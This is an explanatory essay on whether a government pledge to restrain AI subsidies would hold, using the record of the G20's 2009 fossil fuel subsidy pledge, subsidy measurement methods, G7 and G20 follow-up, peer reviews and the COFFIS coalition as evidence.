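# Fossil fuel subsidy pledges and AI subsidies: would public support for AI survive a commitment to restrain it?

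## What counts as a subsidy, and what would it mean to restrain one for AI?

A fossil fuel subsidy is public support that makes coal, oil, gas or fossil-fuel electricity cheaper to buy or more profitable to produce. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, promised in Pittsburgh to phase out over the medium term "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption. Fossil fuel subsidies still cost $725 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), using the narrower of the IMF's two definitions.

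Governments now also support artificial intelligence, with money for chips, tax breaks for data centres and help with the cost of using AI. If they promised to cut that support, would it shrink, or would it continue the way much of the support for fossil fuels did?

The G20 pledge is a natural test case because large governments jointly promised to cut public money for an industry they consider strategic, and enough time has passed to see the result. Relative to the size of the economy, fossil fuel subsidies were lower in 2022 than in 2010 in only 32% of member countries, according to the tracker data that Hizliok, Monsignori and Scheer cite in a commentary for the London School of Economics. But subsidies can outlast a promise to cut them for several reasons, and not all of those reasons apply to AI. If fuel subsidies lasted mainly because motorists defend cheap petrol, the record is a poor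 guide to whether a tax break on servers would last, since few voters have heard of it. The record is a much better guide if fuel subsidies lasted because ministers could call them vital to national security, as ministers talk about chips in the same way.

### What the word covers

Most governments share the legal definition of a subsidy in the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*. Under it, a subsidy requires a financial contribution by a government or public body, and that contribution must benefit somebody. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, a purchase of shares, a loan guarantee, a tax that the government would normally collect but doesn't, or goods and services "other than general infrastructure". The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains that other countries can act against a subsidy only if it is "specific", meaning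 that it goes to one company or a special group of companies.

A definition that works for both fuel and AI can keep most of this. A subsidy is public support that lowers a cost or raises an income for chosen producers or users, and it includes grants, tax relief, cheap loans, equity on soft terms and prices below cost. Because the support must go to chosen recipients, a state-funded substation that serves a single data-centre campus is probably a subsidy, while a public road is not a subsidy to the lorries that use it.

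The size of a subsidy is often much smaller than the headline sum. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, a campaign document, lists federal support for the American AI industry, including a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. If the government charged 4% on that loan where a bank would have charged 7% (these rates are invented), the subsidy would be about $30 million a year. Likewise, a government that buys a company's shares at the market price gives it no better terms than other investors would. The same list includes faster government adoption of AI and help with sales to other countries. Both are good for the industry, but an agency that pays the ordinary price for software it uses is not subsidising the seller.

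Consumer support lowers what buyers pay, while producer support lowers the costs or raises the income of firms that extract or refine fuel or generate electricity. The IMF's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* classifies 85% of explicit fossil fuel subsidies as consumer support and 15% as producer support. One form of producer support is accelerated depreciation, which lets a firm deduct the cost of its equipment from taxable profit sooner than usual.

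### Explicit and implicit subsidies

An explicit subsidy holds a fuel's price below the cost of supplying it. The IMF's explicit total also includes direct support to producers. An implicit subsidy, as the IMF defines it, is the pollution, climate damage and ordinary consumption tax that the price leaves out. In the IMF's example, a litre of diesel costs $0.50 to supply and sells for $0.35, so the explicit subsidy is $0.15. Using that litre also does $0.60 of harm through climate change, dirty air, congestion and accidents, none of which the driver pays for. Consumption tax on that $0.60 would add another $0.03, at an effective rate of 5% because households buy only a quarter of the diesel. The implicit subsidy is therefore $0.63, about four times the explicit one.

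Ending the explicit subsidy means selling diesel at $0.50, while ending the implicit one as well means selling it at $1.13, which takes a large new tax. In estimates that put fossil fuel subsidies in the trillions of dollars, most of the total is tax that governments never charged. The G20 pledge makes more sense as a promise about the smaller, explicit subsidies.

One could stretch the idea to AI by counting, for example, the unpriced pollution from a gas turbine beside a data centre. That would turn a pledge about budgets into a pledge to tax or regulate AI, which is a separate question.

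### The price gap

Governments don't always publish what they spend, so analysts often estimate a fuel subsidy from outside. The usual tool is the price gap, the difference between what buyers pay and what supply costs. The IEA's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* gives the formula that the International Energy Agency uses:

Subsidy = (reference price − end-user price) × units consumed

The reference price represents the full cost of supply. For a country that imports its fuel, it is roughly the price at the nearest international hub plus freight, distribution and any value-added tax.

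When a government fixes the price of petrol, the subsidy can grow without any minister proposing an increase or parliament voting on one. If a country imports all its petrol at a supply cost of $0.70 a litre, fixes the pump price at $0.45 and sells 20 billion litres a year, the state pays $0.25 a litre, or $5 billion a year. If the world price then jumps and the supply cost reaches $1.00, the subsidy rises to $0.55 a litre. Drivers still pay $0.45, so they have no reason to drive less, and the same 20 billion litres now cost the state $11 billion. A 43% rise in the supply cost has more than doubled the subsidy. The IMF attributes the surge in explicit subsidies in 2022 partly to fixed pricing of this sort.

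Conversely, if the supply cost dropped from $0.70 to $0.50, the bill would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, and the government could truthfully announce an 80% cut in fuel subsidies without having changed its policy. Checking whether a government kept its promise therefore requires separating the effects of its decisions from those of oil prices.

In a country that exports fuel, a subsidy can exist without any government spending. Suppose a state oil company can produce petrol for $0.30 a litre and sells it at home for $0.45, while foreign buyers would pay $0.70. The company makes money on every domestic litre and the treasury spends nothing, so the budget shows no subsidy to cut. The IEA still records a subsidy of $0.25 a litre, because that is the income the country gave up by not selling at the world price. The IEA calls this subsidy "implicit", but the IMF uses the same word for a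 different measure, which concerns pollution and tax.

The price-gap method misses some subsidies, and these omissions matter more for AI than for fuel. The IEA acknowledges that the method leaves out subsidies for research and production, which need not lower the final price, and so understates the total. Electricity has no world price, so the IEA builds a reference price from each country's average cost of generating and delivering power, with no allowance for building new capacity. If a data centre is so large that the grid needs a new power station to serve it, and it pays the average rate, the price gap is zero, even if the new station costs far more than average and other customers cover the difference.

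### Tax exemptions and inventories

A tax exemption is revenue that a government gives up by not taxing a chosen activity. Suppose petrol costs $0.70 a litre to supply and ordinary drivers pay a further $0.40 in fuel duty, but farmers don't. The price gap for farmers is zero, because they pay the full cost of supply and the reference price leaves out fuel duties. The exemption still saves them $0.40 a litre.

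Identifying support like this requires a subsidy inventory, a published list of a government's subsidies and the cost of each. The OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich countries, has compiled one for fossil fuels since 2013, and the latest edition covers 49 countries. It measures each tax break against the country's own normal tax rules. If the government in the example raised the duty on everyone except farmers, the recorded support for farmers would therefore rise, even though they paid the same as before. If it abolished the duty altogether, the recorded support would fall to zero, even though petrol would be cheaper for everyone else.

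The inventory relies on official sources, so a country with open budgets can appear to subsidize more than a secretive one. It also depends on governments' consent: the OECD removed all American figures, including those for past years, from the latest edition at the United States' request.

Totals therefore depend heavily on method. Kojima and Koplow (2015) set out to explain why published global figures ranged from half a trillion dollars to two trillion in their World Bank paper, *Fossil Fuel Subsidies*. For 2024, the OECD (2025) and the IEA jointly published a total of $916 billion, compared with the IMF's $725 billion. The joint total combines price gaps with tax breaks and direct transfers.

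A tax exemption, like a frozen pump price, can also cost a government more over time without any new decision. Say a state waives a 6% sales tax on data-centre equipment. If companies buy $2 billion of servers a year, the state gives up $120 million. If the boom raises purchases to $10 billion, it gives up $600 million under the same law.

### Compute and deployment subsidies

Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. Support for building it is mostly producer support. A deployment subsidy is public money that lowers the price of using AI, through vouchers, subsidised chip time or state-paid subscriptions, so it is closer to a subsidy that lowers the price of petrol.

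*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) cites Beijing's city government, which committed 100 million RMB a year in computing subsidies to firms that offer services based on large AI models. This falls on the border between the two kinds of support, because the firms may use the chip time to adapt a model to their own data as well as to serve customers. The price gap would be easy to calculate. If an hour on a chip rents for $2 and the city pays half, the gap is $1. But because the city has committed a fixed sum, a doubling of chip prices would give firms fewer hours without raising the city's bill. A frozen pump price or an uncapped tax exemption puts no such limit on what the government spends.

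The recipient of a subsidy does not always keep the full benefit. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, considers a government that reimburses a company for part of the cost of each unit of AI it uses. It shows that the AI model's developer can respond by changing its licence fee and by making the model more or less adaptable, which may offset some of the help. Money given to users can therefore reach the developer, which then has a reason to defend the subsidy too.

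### Three different promises

A government that promised to "restrain AI" could mean that it would spend less public money on AI, allow less compute, or slow AI development. Each can happen without the others, though they are easy to confuse because less money might lead to fewer data centres, and fewer data centres might lead to slower progress.

Some American states have already cut data-centre subsidies on their own. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) counted at least 25 states with bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax subsidies for data centres. Eight states passed one, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that opponents of the exemptions point to signs that much of the construction would go ahead without them. If they are right, repeal would save money without greatly reducing the supply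 of compute.

A government could also block new data centres through planning law, at little cost to the treasury, while paying for its citizens' AI subscriptions. The US government has done nearly the opposite. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, and that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time.

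Slowing AI development is separate from restraining subsidies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. People could still run existing models. A government could join such a regime and still subsidise chips, buildings and subscriptions. It might even have to spend more to pay for monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026, which asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. Trump rejected a slowdown that September, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, adds that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be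 out of reach.

Verification, meaning checks by someone other than the government that made the promise, would work differently for a limit on computing than for a limit on spending. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed international AI agreements, some of which limit computing. Under Barnett's regime, inspectors have to find the hardware and monitor what it does. To check a limit on spending, they would need budgets, tax records and loan terms, which are easier to hand over but also easier to dispute.

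The G20 pledge covered subsidies, not drilling, so its record bears on a promise to spend less public money on AI, and only loosely on the other two.

No group of governments appears to have promised to restrain AI subsidies, so such a promise has to be treated as hypothetical. The nearest thing is a stated aim that covers only one input to AI, chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce lists, among the outcomes of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a common approach to semiconductor investment that aims at security of supply and at "avoiding subsidy races". More recent diplomacy has concentrated on supply. In November 2026, ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The cuts by American states were made by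 individual legislatures and governors, who owe nobody abroad an explanation if they reverse them.

A hypothetical commitment on AI subsidies could copy the G20 and promise a phase-out, or it could be a standstill, a promise not to add new subsidies or enlarge existing ones. To apply a standstill to an uncapped tax exemption, the signatories would first have to settle whether "enlarge" refers to the exemption's legal terms or to the revenue the government forgoes, which can grow without any change in the law.

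## What happened to fossil fuel subsidies after governments pledged to end them?

Governments repeated the 2009 promise many times, yet fossil fuel subsidies in 2024 were still about as large as in 2015. Between those years they fell somewhat, more than doubled during the energy crisis of 2022, and fell again. World energy prices explain most of those swings, and it is harder to tell whether the promise had any effect of its own.

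### The promises

The first joint pledges came in 2009 from the G20, the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and APEC, a forum of economies around the Pacific, according to Hizliok and colleagues' chronology. None of them set a deadline. In 2016 the G7 leaders gave themselves until 2025.

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015, also call for reforming these subsidies. According to a 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, the think-tank network that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, this gives every UN member a 2030 deadline. Hizliok and colleagues evidently don't count this as a deadline, since they describe the G7 as the only group of countries with one.

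Governments made similar statements at the UN climate summits of 2021, 2022 and 2023. At the 2023 summit, 12 countries also founded the Coalition on Phasing Out Fossil Fuel Incentives Including Subsidies (COFFIS), which now has 17 members (TPI Centre, *Fossil fuel subsidies after 2025*, 2026). Each member must publish a subsidy inventory within a year of joining and a phase-out plan within two. Hizliok and colleagues also drew on work by the TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, so the two commentaries are not independent.

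The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that argues for subsidy reform, points to G7 and G20 statements on fossil fuel subsidies every year since 2009 in *How the G7 Can Advance Action on Fossil Fuel Subsidies in 2025* (2025). In 2024 the G7 agreed to work towards a common definition of "inefficient", the word that limits which subsidies the pledge covers. But G7 leaders left the commitment out in 2025, and G20 leaders did the same at their summit in South Africa later that year, according to IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025). The G7's June 2026 statement asked oil importers to build up strategic reserves, according to Brazil Sun's *G7 leaders call for resilient global growth* (2026), which mentions no subsidy pledge.

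The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and has so far left the pledge aside. Energy ministers met in Houston in September 2026 and agreed on four outcomes, covering access to energy and clean cooking, supply-chain security, infrastructure, and water. The U.S. Department of Energy's account of the meeting, *Energy Department Advances U.S. Energy Priorities at G20 Energy Abundance Ministerial* (2026), lists no outcome on subsidies and affirms the "essential role" of hydrocarbons. The ministers also endorsed liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) as a cooking fuel for people who now burn wood or dung. LPG is much cleaner than either, but IISD had singled out LPG subsidies, worth about $35 billion in 2022, as something the G20 could reform.

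A later meeting of G20 ministers ended without a joint communiqué. Deccan Chronicle's *No Joint Communique At G20 Meet* (2026) quotes a statement that every country is "entitled to make its own sovereign choices" about energy. The leaders could still restate the pledge when they meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, but that looks unlikely. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume for the summit, has "affordable energy abundance" as one of its three themes.

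G20 leaders had already dropped the pledge before the American presidency, at a summit chaired by South Africa. By IISD's account, the United States opposed climate language there that most other members supported. Nobody appears to have formally withdrawn the 2009 pledge.

### The totals

Black and colleagues, whose IMF estimates cover 170 countries, put explicit subsidies at 0.5% of world GDP in 2020, a peak of 1.3% (about $1.4 trillion) in 2022, and 0.6% ($725 billion) in 2024. Their series starts in 2015, so it doesn't cover the first six years of the pledge. For most countries, the 2024 figure relies on fuel use projected from 2023 data.

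The joint estimate from the OECD and the IEA is higher, though it fell by 11%, from $1,031 billion in 2023 to $916 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure combines $598 billion from fuel sold below its reference price, $200 billion in tax breaks and $171 billion in direct payments from budgets. These add up to $969 billion, which is more than the total, presumably because some support appears in both organisations' data and they count it only once.

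IISD puts fossil fuel subsidies in the G20 alone at $794 billion in 2023. Emerging economies nearly halved their subsidies from the 2022 level, while advanced economies raised theirs by almost 15%. In IISD's separate G7 series, subsidies rose from $71 billion in 2016 to a record $282 billion in 2023, both in 2023 prices.

A study for Greenpeace by FÖS, a German think tank, got a very different result for the same seven countries. Using IMF data, it found that subsidies rose from $1.18 trillion in 2016 to $1.36 trillion in 2023, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fossil fuel subsidies in G7 countries grow despite reduction pledges*. The IMF's total for explicit subsidies worldwide peaked at only about $1.4 trillion, so the FÖS figures must include implicit subsidies, meaning the pollution costs and taxes that fuel prices leave out.

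| Who counted | Countries | What the count includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | 170 | Prices below supply cost, plus producer support | 0.5% of world GDP in 2020, 1.3% in 2022, 0.6% in 2024 |
| OECD with the IEA | 82 | Prices below supply cost, budget payments and tax breaks | $1,031 billion in 2023, $916 billion in 2024 |
| IISD | G20 | Consumer and producer subsidies, including budget payments and tax breaks | $794 billion in 2023 |
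| IISD | G7 | As for the G20 | $71 billion in 2016, $282 billion in 2023 |
| FÖS, via Clean Energy Wire | G7 | IMF data, apparently including unpriced pollution | $1.18 trillion in 2016, $1.36 trillion in 2023 |

G7 subsidies either quadrupled or rose by 15% after the leaders set their deadline, depending on whether the total includes unpriced pollution. That pollution is a huge quantity that changes slowly, so including it makes a surge in government payments look small. The choice of measure can also change which countries appear to have cut subsidies. Canada was the only G7 country to reduce its subsidies in the FÖS study, by 11%, while IISD found that Canadian petroleum subsidies had grown 2.2 times since 2019.

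IISD's $282 billion is the more relevant number for a promise about public money, because it is closer to what ministers decide. The IMF's explicit series is better for comparing many countries by one method, but it misses most tax breaks. For example, it doesn't capture Britain's emergency cut in fuel duty, because British petrol still sells well above the cost of supply. IISD describes the cut as one of the crisis measures that proved difficult to remove. Measuring support for AI by the gap between price and supply cost would miss data-centre tax breaks for the same reason.

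The choice of years matters almost as much as the definition of a subsidy. The finding that only 32% of G20 countries reduced their subsidies relative to GDP is based on a comparison of 2010 with 2022, when subsidies were the highest on record. A comparison ending in 2020, when fuel was cheap, would probably have been just as misleading in the G20's favor.

Two editions of the same count may give different totals for the same year. Black and colleagues cite an OECD total of $1.1 trillion for 2023, but the total in the latest edition is $1.031 trillion. The difference is partly because the OECD has since removed the US figures. IISD puts US subsidies at only $17.8 billion that year, so rounding and other revisions probably account for the rest. Comparing the old 2023 figure with the new 2024 one would overstate the fall.

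### The 2025 deadline

In 2023, two years before the G7's deadline, its subsidies were at a record high. The increase that year came from Germany, whose subsidies rose from $18 billion to $83 billion because the government capped prices for gas, heat and electricity. The G7 total rose by only a little over $40 billion, so the other six members' combined subsidies must have fallen.

The deadline then passed without a replacement. In its 2026 assessment of 71 countries, the TPI Centre found only five with an active date for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies: Austria, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Slovenia. None of them is an individual member of the G20. Canada, Germany and Italy let their dates lapse, and their subsidies continue. The other four G7 members had never put the 2025 date into domestic policy, according to a table Hizliok and colleagues published before the deadline.

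The TPI Centre counted promises, and a country without a deadline may still cut its subsidies. Hizliok and colleagues note that the centre does not assess poorer countries on every fossil fuel indicator, so the figure of five of 71 is stronger evidence about rich countries than about the world.

Some G7 governments did make small reforms. IISD credits Canada with reforming nine federal subsidies since the commitment. Italy abolished five subsidies in 2021 and saved €106 million, less than half a percent of the $35 billion its subsidies cost in 2023.

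Provinces and states also undid part of the effort. The growth in Canada's petroleum subsidies came mostly from Ontario, Quebec and Alberta. In the United States, producer subsidies were 76% higher in 2023 than in 2020, mainly because of tax relief from West Virginia, Alaska and Texas. National leaders, not provinces or states, had signed the G7 and G20 pledges. This matters for AI because American states also grant tax breaks to data centres, and a federal promise would not automatically bind them.

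### Reform, or the end of an emergency?

Explicit fossil fuel subsidies roughly halved between 2022 and 2024. Most of the details suggest that governments were not keeping their pledge late, though the drop is the best evidence that they were.

In the OECD data, direct budget payments fell the most from 2023 to 2024, by 22%. Governments had used these payments to compensate people for high energy bills and wound them down once prices eased. Tax breaks fell by 11%. The underpricing that the IEA measures fell by only 6%, and falling supply costs account for some of that.

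The pattern across fuels fits the same explanation. Support fell by 22% for electricity and 13% for natural gas, the fuels at the centre of Europe's emergency schemes, but by only 3% for petroleum. By sector, the OECD found that support for households dropped from $118 billion to $84 billion, while support for transport rose from $112 billion to $114 billion. A real phase-out would probably have cut motor fuel subsidies, which many governments had introduced long before the crisis.

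Much the same reasoning explains why subsidies fell in emerging economies but rose in advanced ones in 2023. Fixed fuel prices are common in emerging economies, so their subsidy bills shrank as soon as world prices dropped. European governments protected consumers with new schemes, and some of the largest schemes cost the most in 2023, after the price spike had passed. So emerging economies could nearly halve their subsidies without much reform, and the 15% rise in advanced economies was partly due to timing.

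The TPI Centre also concludes that the fall came from emergency measures ending and owed little to structural reform. The OECD describes the cost of subsidies as still above its historical average, while Black and colleagues at the IMF describe it as back at pre-pandemic levels. However, Black and colleagues measure subsidies as a share of GDP, which can return to normal as the economy grows even if the dollar cost stays high.

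Some governments did reform their subsidies, mostly before the energy crisis. T20 Brasil cites a count of 53 subsidy reforms or fuel tax increases worldwide between 2015 and 2020. Indonesia removed most of its petrol and diesel subsidies in 2015, which saved $15.6 billion, over a tenth of state spending. India reformed its subsidies for the same two fuels between 2010 and 2014. T20 Brasil adds that the response to the energy crisis may have eroded many of these gains. Reform has continued since then. Ecuador changed its diesel subsidy in 2025 and described the experience to other governments at a World Trade Organization meeting on 3 December 2026 (WTO, *Members exchange experiences on fossil fuel subsidy reform, discuss future work*, 2026).

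### Subsidies without the pledge

It is hard to tell what the pledge achieved because almost every government has endorsed the aim in some form, through the G20, APEC, the UN goals or the climate summits. That leaves no clean comparison group for estimating what governments would have spent without the pledge.

A second method is to remove the effect of energy prices from the change in subsidies. Suppose the cost of supplying petrol falls from $1.00 to $0.70 a litre, while the government raises the pump price from $0.45 to $0.55 (these figures are invented). The subsidy falls by $0.40, from $0.55 to $0.15 a litre. Of that, $0.30 comes from the lower supply cost and would have happened even if the government had left the pump price alone. Only the remaining $0.10 is reform, and even that might have happened without any pledge.

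The published totals do not separate the effects of policy from those of fuel prices. T20 Brasil judges that, apart from a few major reforms in large emerging economies, changes in spending have followed international fuel prices and not policy. The IMF's forecasts give this some support. In 2023 its researchers projected explicit subsidies of 0.7% of world GDP for 2024, and Black and colleagues now estimate 0.6%. If the earlier projection assumed unchanged policies, as the current one does, unexpected reform can't have cut subsidies by much more than 0.1% of world GDP. That is still around $120 billion, though rounding or a mistaken price forecast could easily produce the same gap.

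IISD describes several national steps as "partly driven" by the G7 and G20 commitments, including Canada's framework for phasing out inefficient subsidies and the reviews of each other's subsidies in which the United States, China, Germany, Italy, Mexico and Indonesia took part. That is plausible, because governments would have had little reason to organise such reviews without a common promise. But reviews don't themselves reduce subsidies, and ministers had domestic motives for the reforms that saved substantial sums. Indonesia's reform freed a tenth of the budget, so its finance minister had little need for encouragement from the G20.

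The pledge may also have deterred governments from proposing new subsidies, an effect these totals would not capture. But it did little to restrain subsidies in a crisis. G20 subsidies reached $852 billion in 2022, twice the annual average of the previous decade, while leaders were still repeating the promise every year. That one price shock outweighed any reduction the pledge had achieved by 2020. When oil prices jumped again in 2026, many governments returned to price caps and subsidies.

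## Why did the G20 pledge have so little force?

The G20 pledge took up two paragraphs of a summit declaration and had no legal force, so the only penalty for breaking it was embarrassment. That penalty works only if other people can tell that a government has broken its word, and they mostly couldn't, because each government decided for itself what "inefficient", "wasteful consumption" and "medium term" meant.

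### The wording

Aldy (2015) explains in *Policy surveillance in the G-20 fossil fuel subsidies agreement* that G20 leaders chose the word "inefficient" to leave room for exceptions. They wanted to allow help for poor households, such as American aid for low-income families' energy bills, and support for technologies such as carbon capture that cut emissions from fossil fuels. Both exceptions are easy to defend, but the G20 never agreed on a list of exceptions or a test for new ones. A government could therefore say that cheap diesel for lorries was efficient because it kept food prices down.

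The words "wasteful consumption" narrowed the promise further. A tax break for drilling raises an oil company's profit, but if the oil sells at the world price, motorists pay the same as before. A government could therefore argue that the tax break does not encourage anyone to waste fuel. Canada did not use this argument and promised to phase out tax preferences for companies that extract oil from tar sands.

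Some governments wanted the G20 pledge to include a date, but the leaders settled on "medium term". Other governments later said that the phrase gave them until 2020 or beyond. When the G7's 2025 deadline passed, the TPI Centre could identify which countries had missed it, but the G20 pledge had no deadline to check countries against.

Aldy acknowledges that the pledge may have needed vague wording to win agreement. The G20 and APEC countries that made the promise burned about 96% of the world's coal and 83% of its oil in 2009. Saudi Arabia would have found it much harder to sign a text that plainly covered cheap petrol in oil-exporting countries.

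### Countries with nothing to phase out

By November 2010, eight of the G20's 20 members had told the group they had no fossil fuel subsidies. Rowell (2010) reports this in *G20*, citing an evaluation by Oil Change International, a campaign group, and the subsidy researchers Earth Track. Aldy compares what ten members reported with estimates for 2011 by the OECD and the IEA. The table gives the figures for eight of the ten, in billions of dollars.

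| Country | Reported to the G20 | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 61 |
| Russia | 0 | 40 |
| China | 0 | 31 |
| India | 14 | 40 |
| Indonesia | 15 | 21 |
| United States | 4 | 12 |
| Germany | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 0 | under 2 |

Across all ten countries, governments reported about a sixth of the amount in outside estimates. That fraction is too high, because the outside figures for the developing countries and Russia leave out producer subsidies.

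Saudi Arabia reported that it had no subsidies, and its argument did not depend on the word "inefficient". Its government argued that petrol and diesel sold at home for more than they cost to extract and refine, so there was no subsidy. The IEA's $61 billion estimate measures forgone income, which the Saudi government does not count. Japan also reported no subsidies, but outside estimates for Japan were close to zero too.

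The outside estimates were not a very solid standard either. For the United States, the OECD's figures for producers and consumers add up to about $12 billion, while the IMF's wider measure, which includes unpriced pollution, came to $517 billion. A government could cite this gap of more than $500 billion to dismiss the outside figures. Aldy calls the IMF's approach "quite peculiar", since few countries set their fuel taxes to match the harm fuel does.

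### How the reviews worked

The leaders told their energy and finance ministers to identify their own country's subsidies, draw up a plan for ending them and report back. The G20 published a summary of these lists and plans at its 2010 summit in Toronto.

Four international organisations, the IEA, the OECD, the World Bank and OPEC (the oil exporters' group), studied the subsidies, assessed the countries' plans and estimated what reform would do for the economy and the climate. They had no power to add anything to a country's list.

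In 2013 the leaders endorsed a third step, in which countries would review each other. China and the United States went first, in 2014, and Germany and Mexico followed. The reviews were voluntary, and the country under review chose whether outside experts could take part. Unless it agreed to a broader assessment, its peers examined only the subsidies it had marked for phase-out, so if it had marked none, they had nothing to examine.

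### Aldy's case for the reviews

Aldy still considers this system an advance on earlier climate agreements, and compares it with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped industrialised countries' emissions. Only about one in five members of the UN climate convention had a Kyoto target. Reviewers checked rich countries' emissions figures but seldom the policies behind them, and most developing countries filed no more than two emissions inventories in two decades. In the G20, rich and developing countries made the same promise. It also concerned subsidies, which governments can change directly through fuel prices and taxes, whereas they can only influence national emissions.

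The Kyoto Protocol was legally binding, but that didn't help much. Canada avoided any penalty by withdrawing two weeks before the end of the first compliance period, and the United States faced none for never joining.

Aldy also gives reasons why scrutiny might work without penalties. Finance ministries, which largely run the G20, tend to dislike fuel subsidies, and a finance minister could cite the pledge to colleagues who want to keep them. Industries often defend cheap energy by arguing that their foreign competitors have it, and that defence weakens if outsiders can confirm that the competitors are losing it too. Some evidence from other fields suggests that disclosure alone can change behaviour. When American companies had to publish their releases of toxic chemicals, their share prices suffered and they cut the releases.

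### What the reviews changed

China is the best evidence that the process improved disclosure. In 2010 China reported no inefficient subsidies, but four years later it volunteered for the first peer review. Such a review begins with subsidies the country has named, so China presumably had to name some.

Other governments did less. The international organisations published their first joint reports in 2010, but the G20's 2012 compilation of progress reports included nothing from Saudi Arabia and listed Russia's subsidies as zero. Neither country was among the six peer-review participants that IISD named in its G7 briefing, although together they accounted for almost half of the outside estimate for Aldy's ten countries.

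Subsidies that a government cut because of a review are even harder to find. Oil Change International and Earth Track concluded in 2010 that no country had started a reform in response to the pledge. About half the members had named at least one policy for reduction, but all of these changes, including Canada's promise on tar sands, were already under way on earlier timetables. The evaluation came from critics of the industry only a year after Pittsburgh, so it isn't enough on its own to show what a "medium term" promise would eventually achieve.

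The reviews don't explain the later reforms either. Aldy notes that India and Indonesia moved ahead after oil prices began to fall in 2014, which suggests that cheap oil gave them the opportunity. India is not on IISD's list of participants, and Indonesia carried out its 2015 reform before its own review, since the first two rounds covered only other countries. Among the countries reviewed early, the United States government proposed ending its subsidies but could not get the legislation passed, and Germany, reviewed in the second round, was responsible for the G7's increase in subsidies in 2023.

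Aldy identified the main weakness in 2015, before most of this happened. If countries do not agree on what a subsidy is, reviewers cannot measure progress, praise success or shame failure. He also noticed that 22 of the G20 and APEC countries listed climate targets or policies in 2010 under the Copenhagen Accord, a UN climate deal, and none of them mentioned fossil fuel subsidies. Finance ministries had negotiated the subsidy pledge, while environment ministries had negotiated the climate commitments.

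The G20 did ask for plans, reports and reviews, so the TPI Centre goes a little too far in describing the pledge as lacking transparency mechanisms, deadlines and roadmaps. But reviewers also needed an agreed written standard for judging what countries reported. Without one, they could tell Saudi Arabia that its petrol was cheap, but not that it had broken a promise.

### Proposals for repair

In 2024 the political scientist Jakob Skovgaard and co-authors proposed in *npj Climate Action* that each country publish a roadmap with deadlines and milestones, make biannual progress reports, and accept a standstill on fossil fuel subsidies. IISD's *Revitalizing International Fossil Fuel Subsidy Phase-Out Commitments Through Roadmaps, Closing Loopholes, and Support* summarises the proposals.

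One proposal to close the loophole in "inefficient" would reverse the burden of proof. All fossil fuel subsidies would count as inefficient until the government that pays them showed otherwise. A government that subsidizes diesel for farmers, for example, would have to explain why diesel is a better way to help them than cash, whereas at present critics have to argue that the subsidy is wasteful.

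Poorer countries would state in their roadmaps what money and technical help they needed, and rich countries or development banks would invest as those countries completed the steps. A government that raises fuel prices needs a way to compensate poor households the same day, and many governments lack the money or the administrative systems to do so.

Each of these changes addresses a defect in the pledge, but they leave gaps. Reversing the burden of proof would have little effect on a government that denies having any subsidies, as Saudi Arabia did, so the signatories would first need to agree on what counts as a subsidy. Someone other than the government would also have to judge its justification, or the government could keep defining "efficient" however it wanted. A standstill would have ruled out many of the schemes Europe introduced in 2022, but it would not cap the cost of an existing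 freeze on pump prices.

### COFFIS

Members of the COFFIS coalition must produce an inventory of their fossil fuel subsidies within one year and a phase-out plan within two. According to COFFIS's account of its mission, the inventory must cover indirect support, such as discounts and incomplete pricing, so a country can't reach zero by counting only cash payments. In October 2025 the members agreed on minimum standards for these inventories.

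The coalition had 17 members until Tuvalu and Vanuatu joined on 17 November 2026 (Ledua, 2026, *Tuvalu and Vanuatu join global push to end fossil fuel subsidies*). Of the 19, only Canada, France and the United Kingdom are individual members of the G20. Germany and Brazil were discussing membership in spring 2026, but the governments with the largest subsidies, such as China, India, Russia and Iran, are not members.

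Coalition members have been late to publish their subsidy inventories. The first 13 agreed to do so by the November 2024 climate summit, but only the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Ireland did, according to Climate Home News' *Coalition against fossil fuel subsidies expands but misses initial targets*. By April 2026, Austria, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had also published, bringing the total to eight of 17 members, according to PINA's *Marshall Islands steps up as Co-chair of global coalition*. Britain had joined in November 2024 and published about five months after its one-year deadline. Half of the 12 founders, including Canada and Denmark, had still not published an inventory.

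CAN Europe (2026), a network of climate groups, counted fewer valid inventories, only three in 2025. Both counts may be right, because members promised a new inventory every year and CAN Europe applies its own test of validity.

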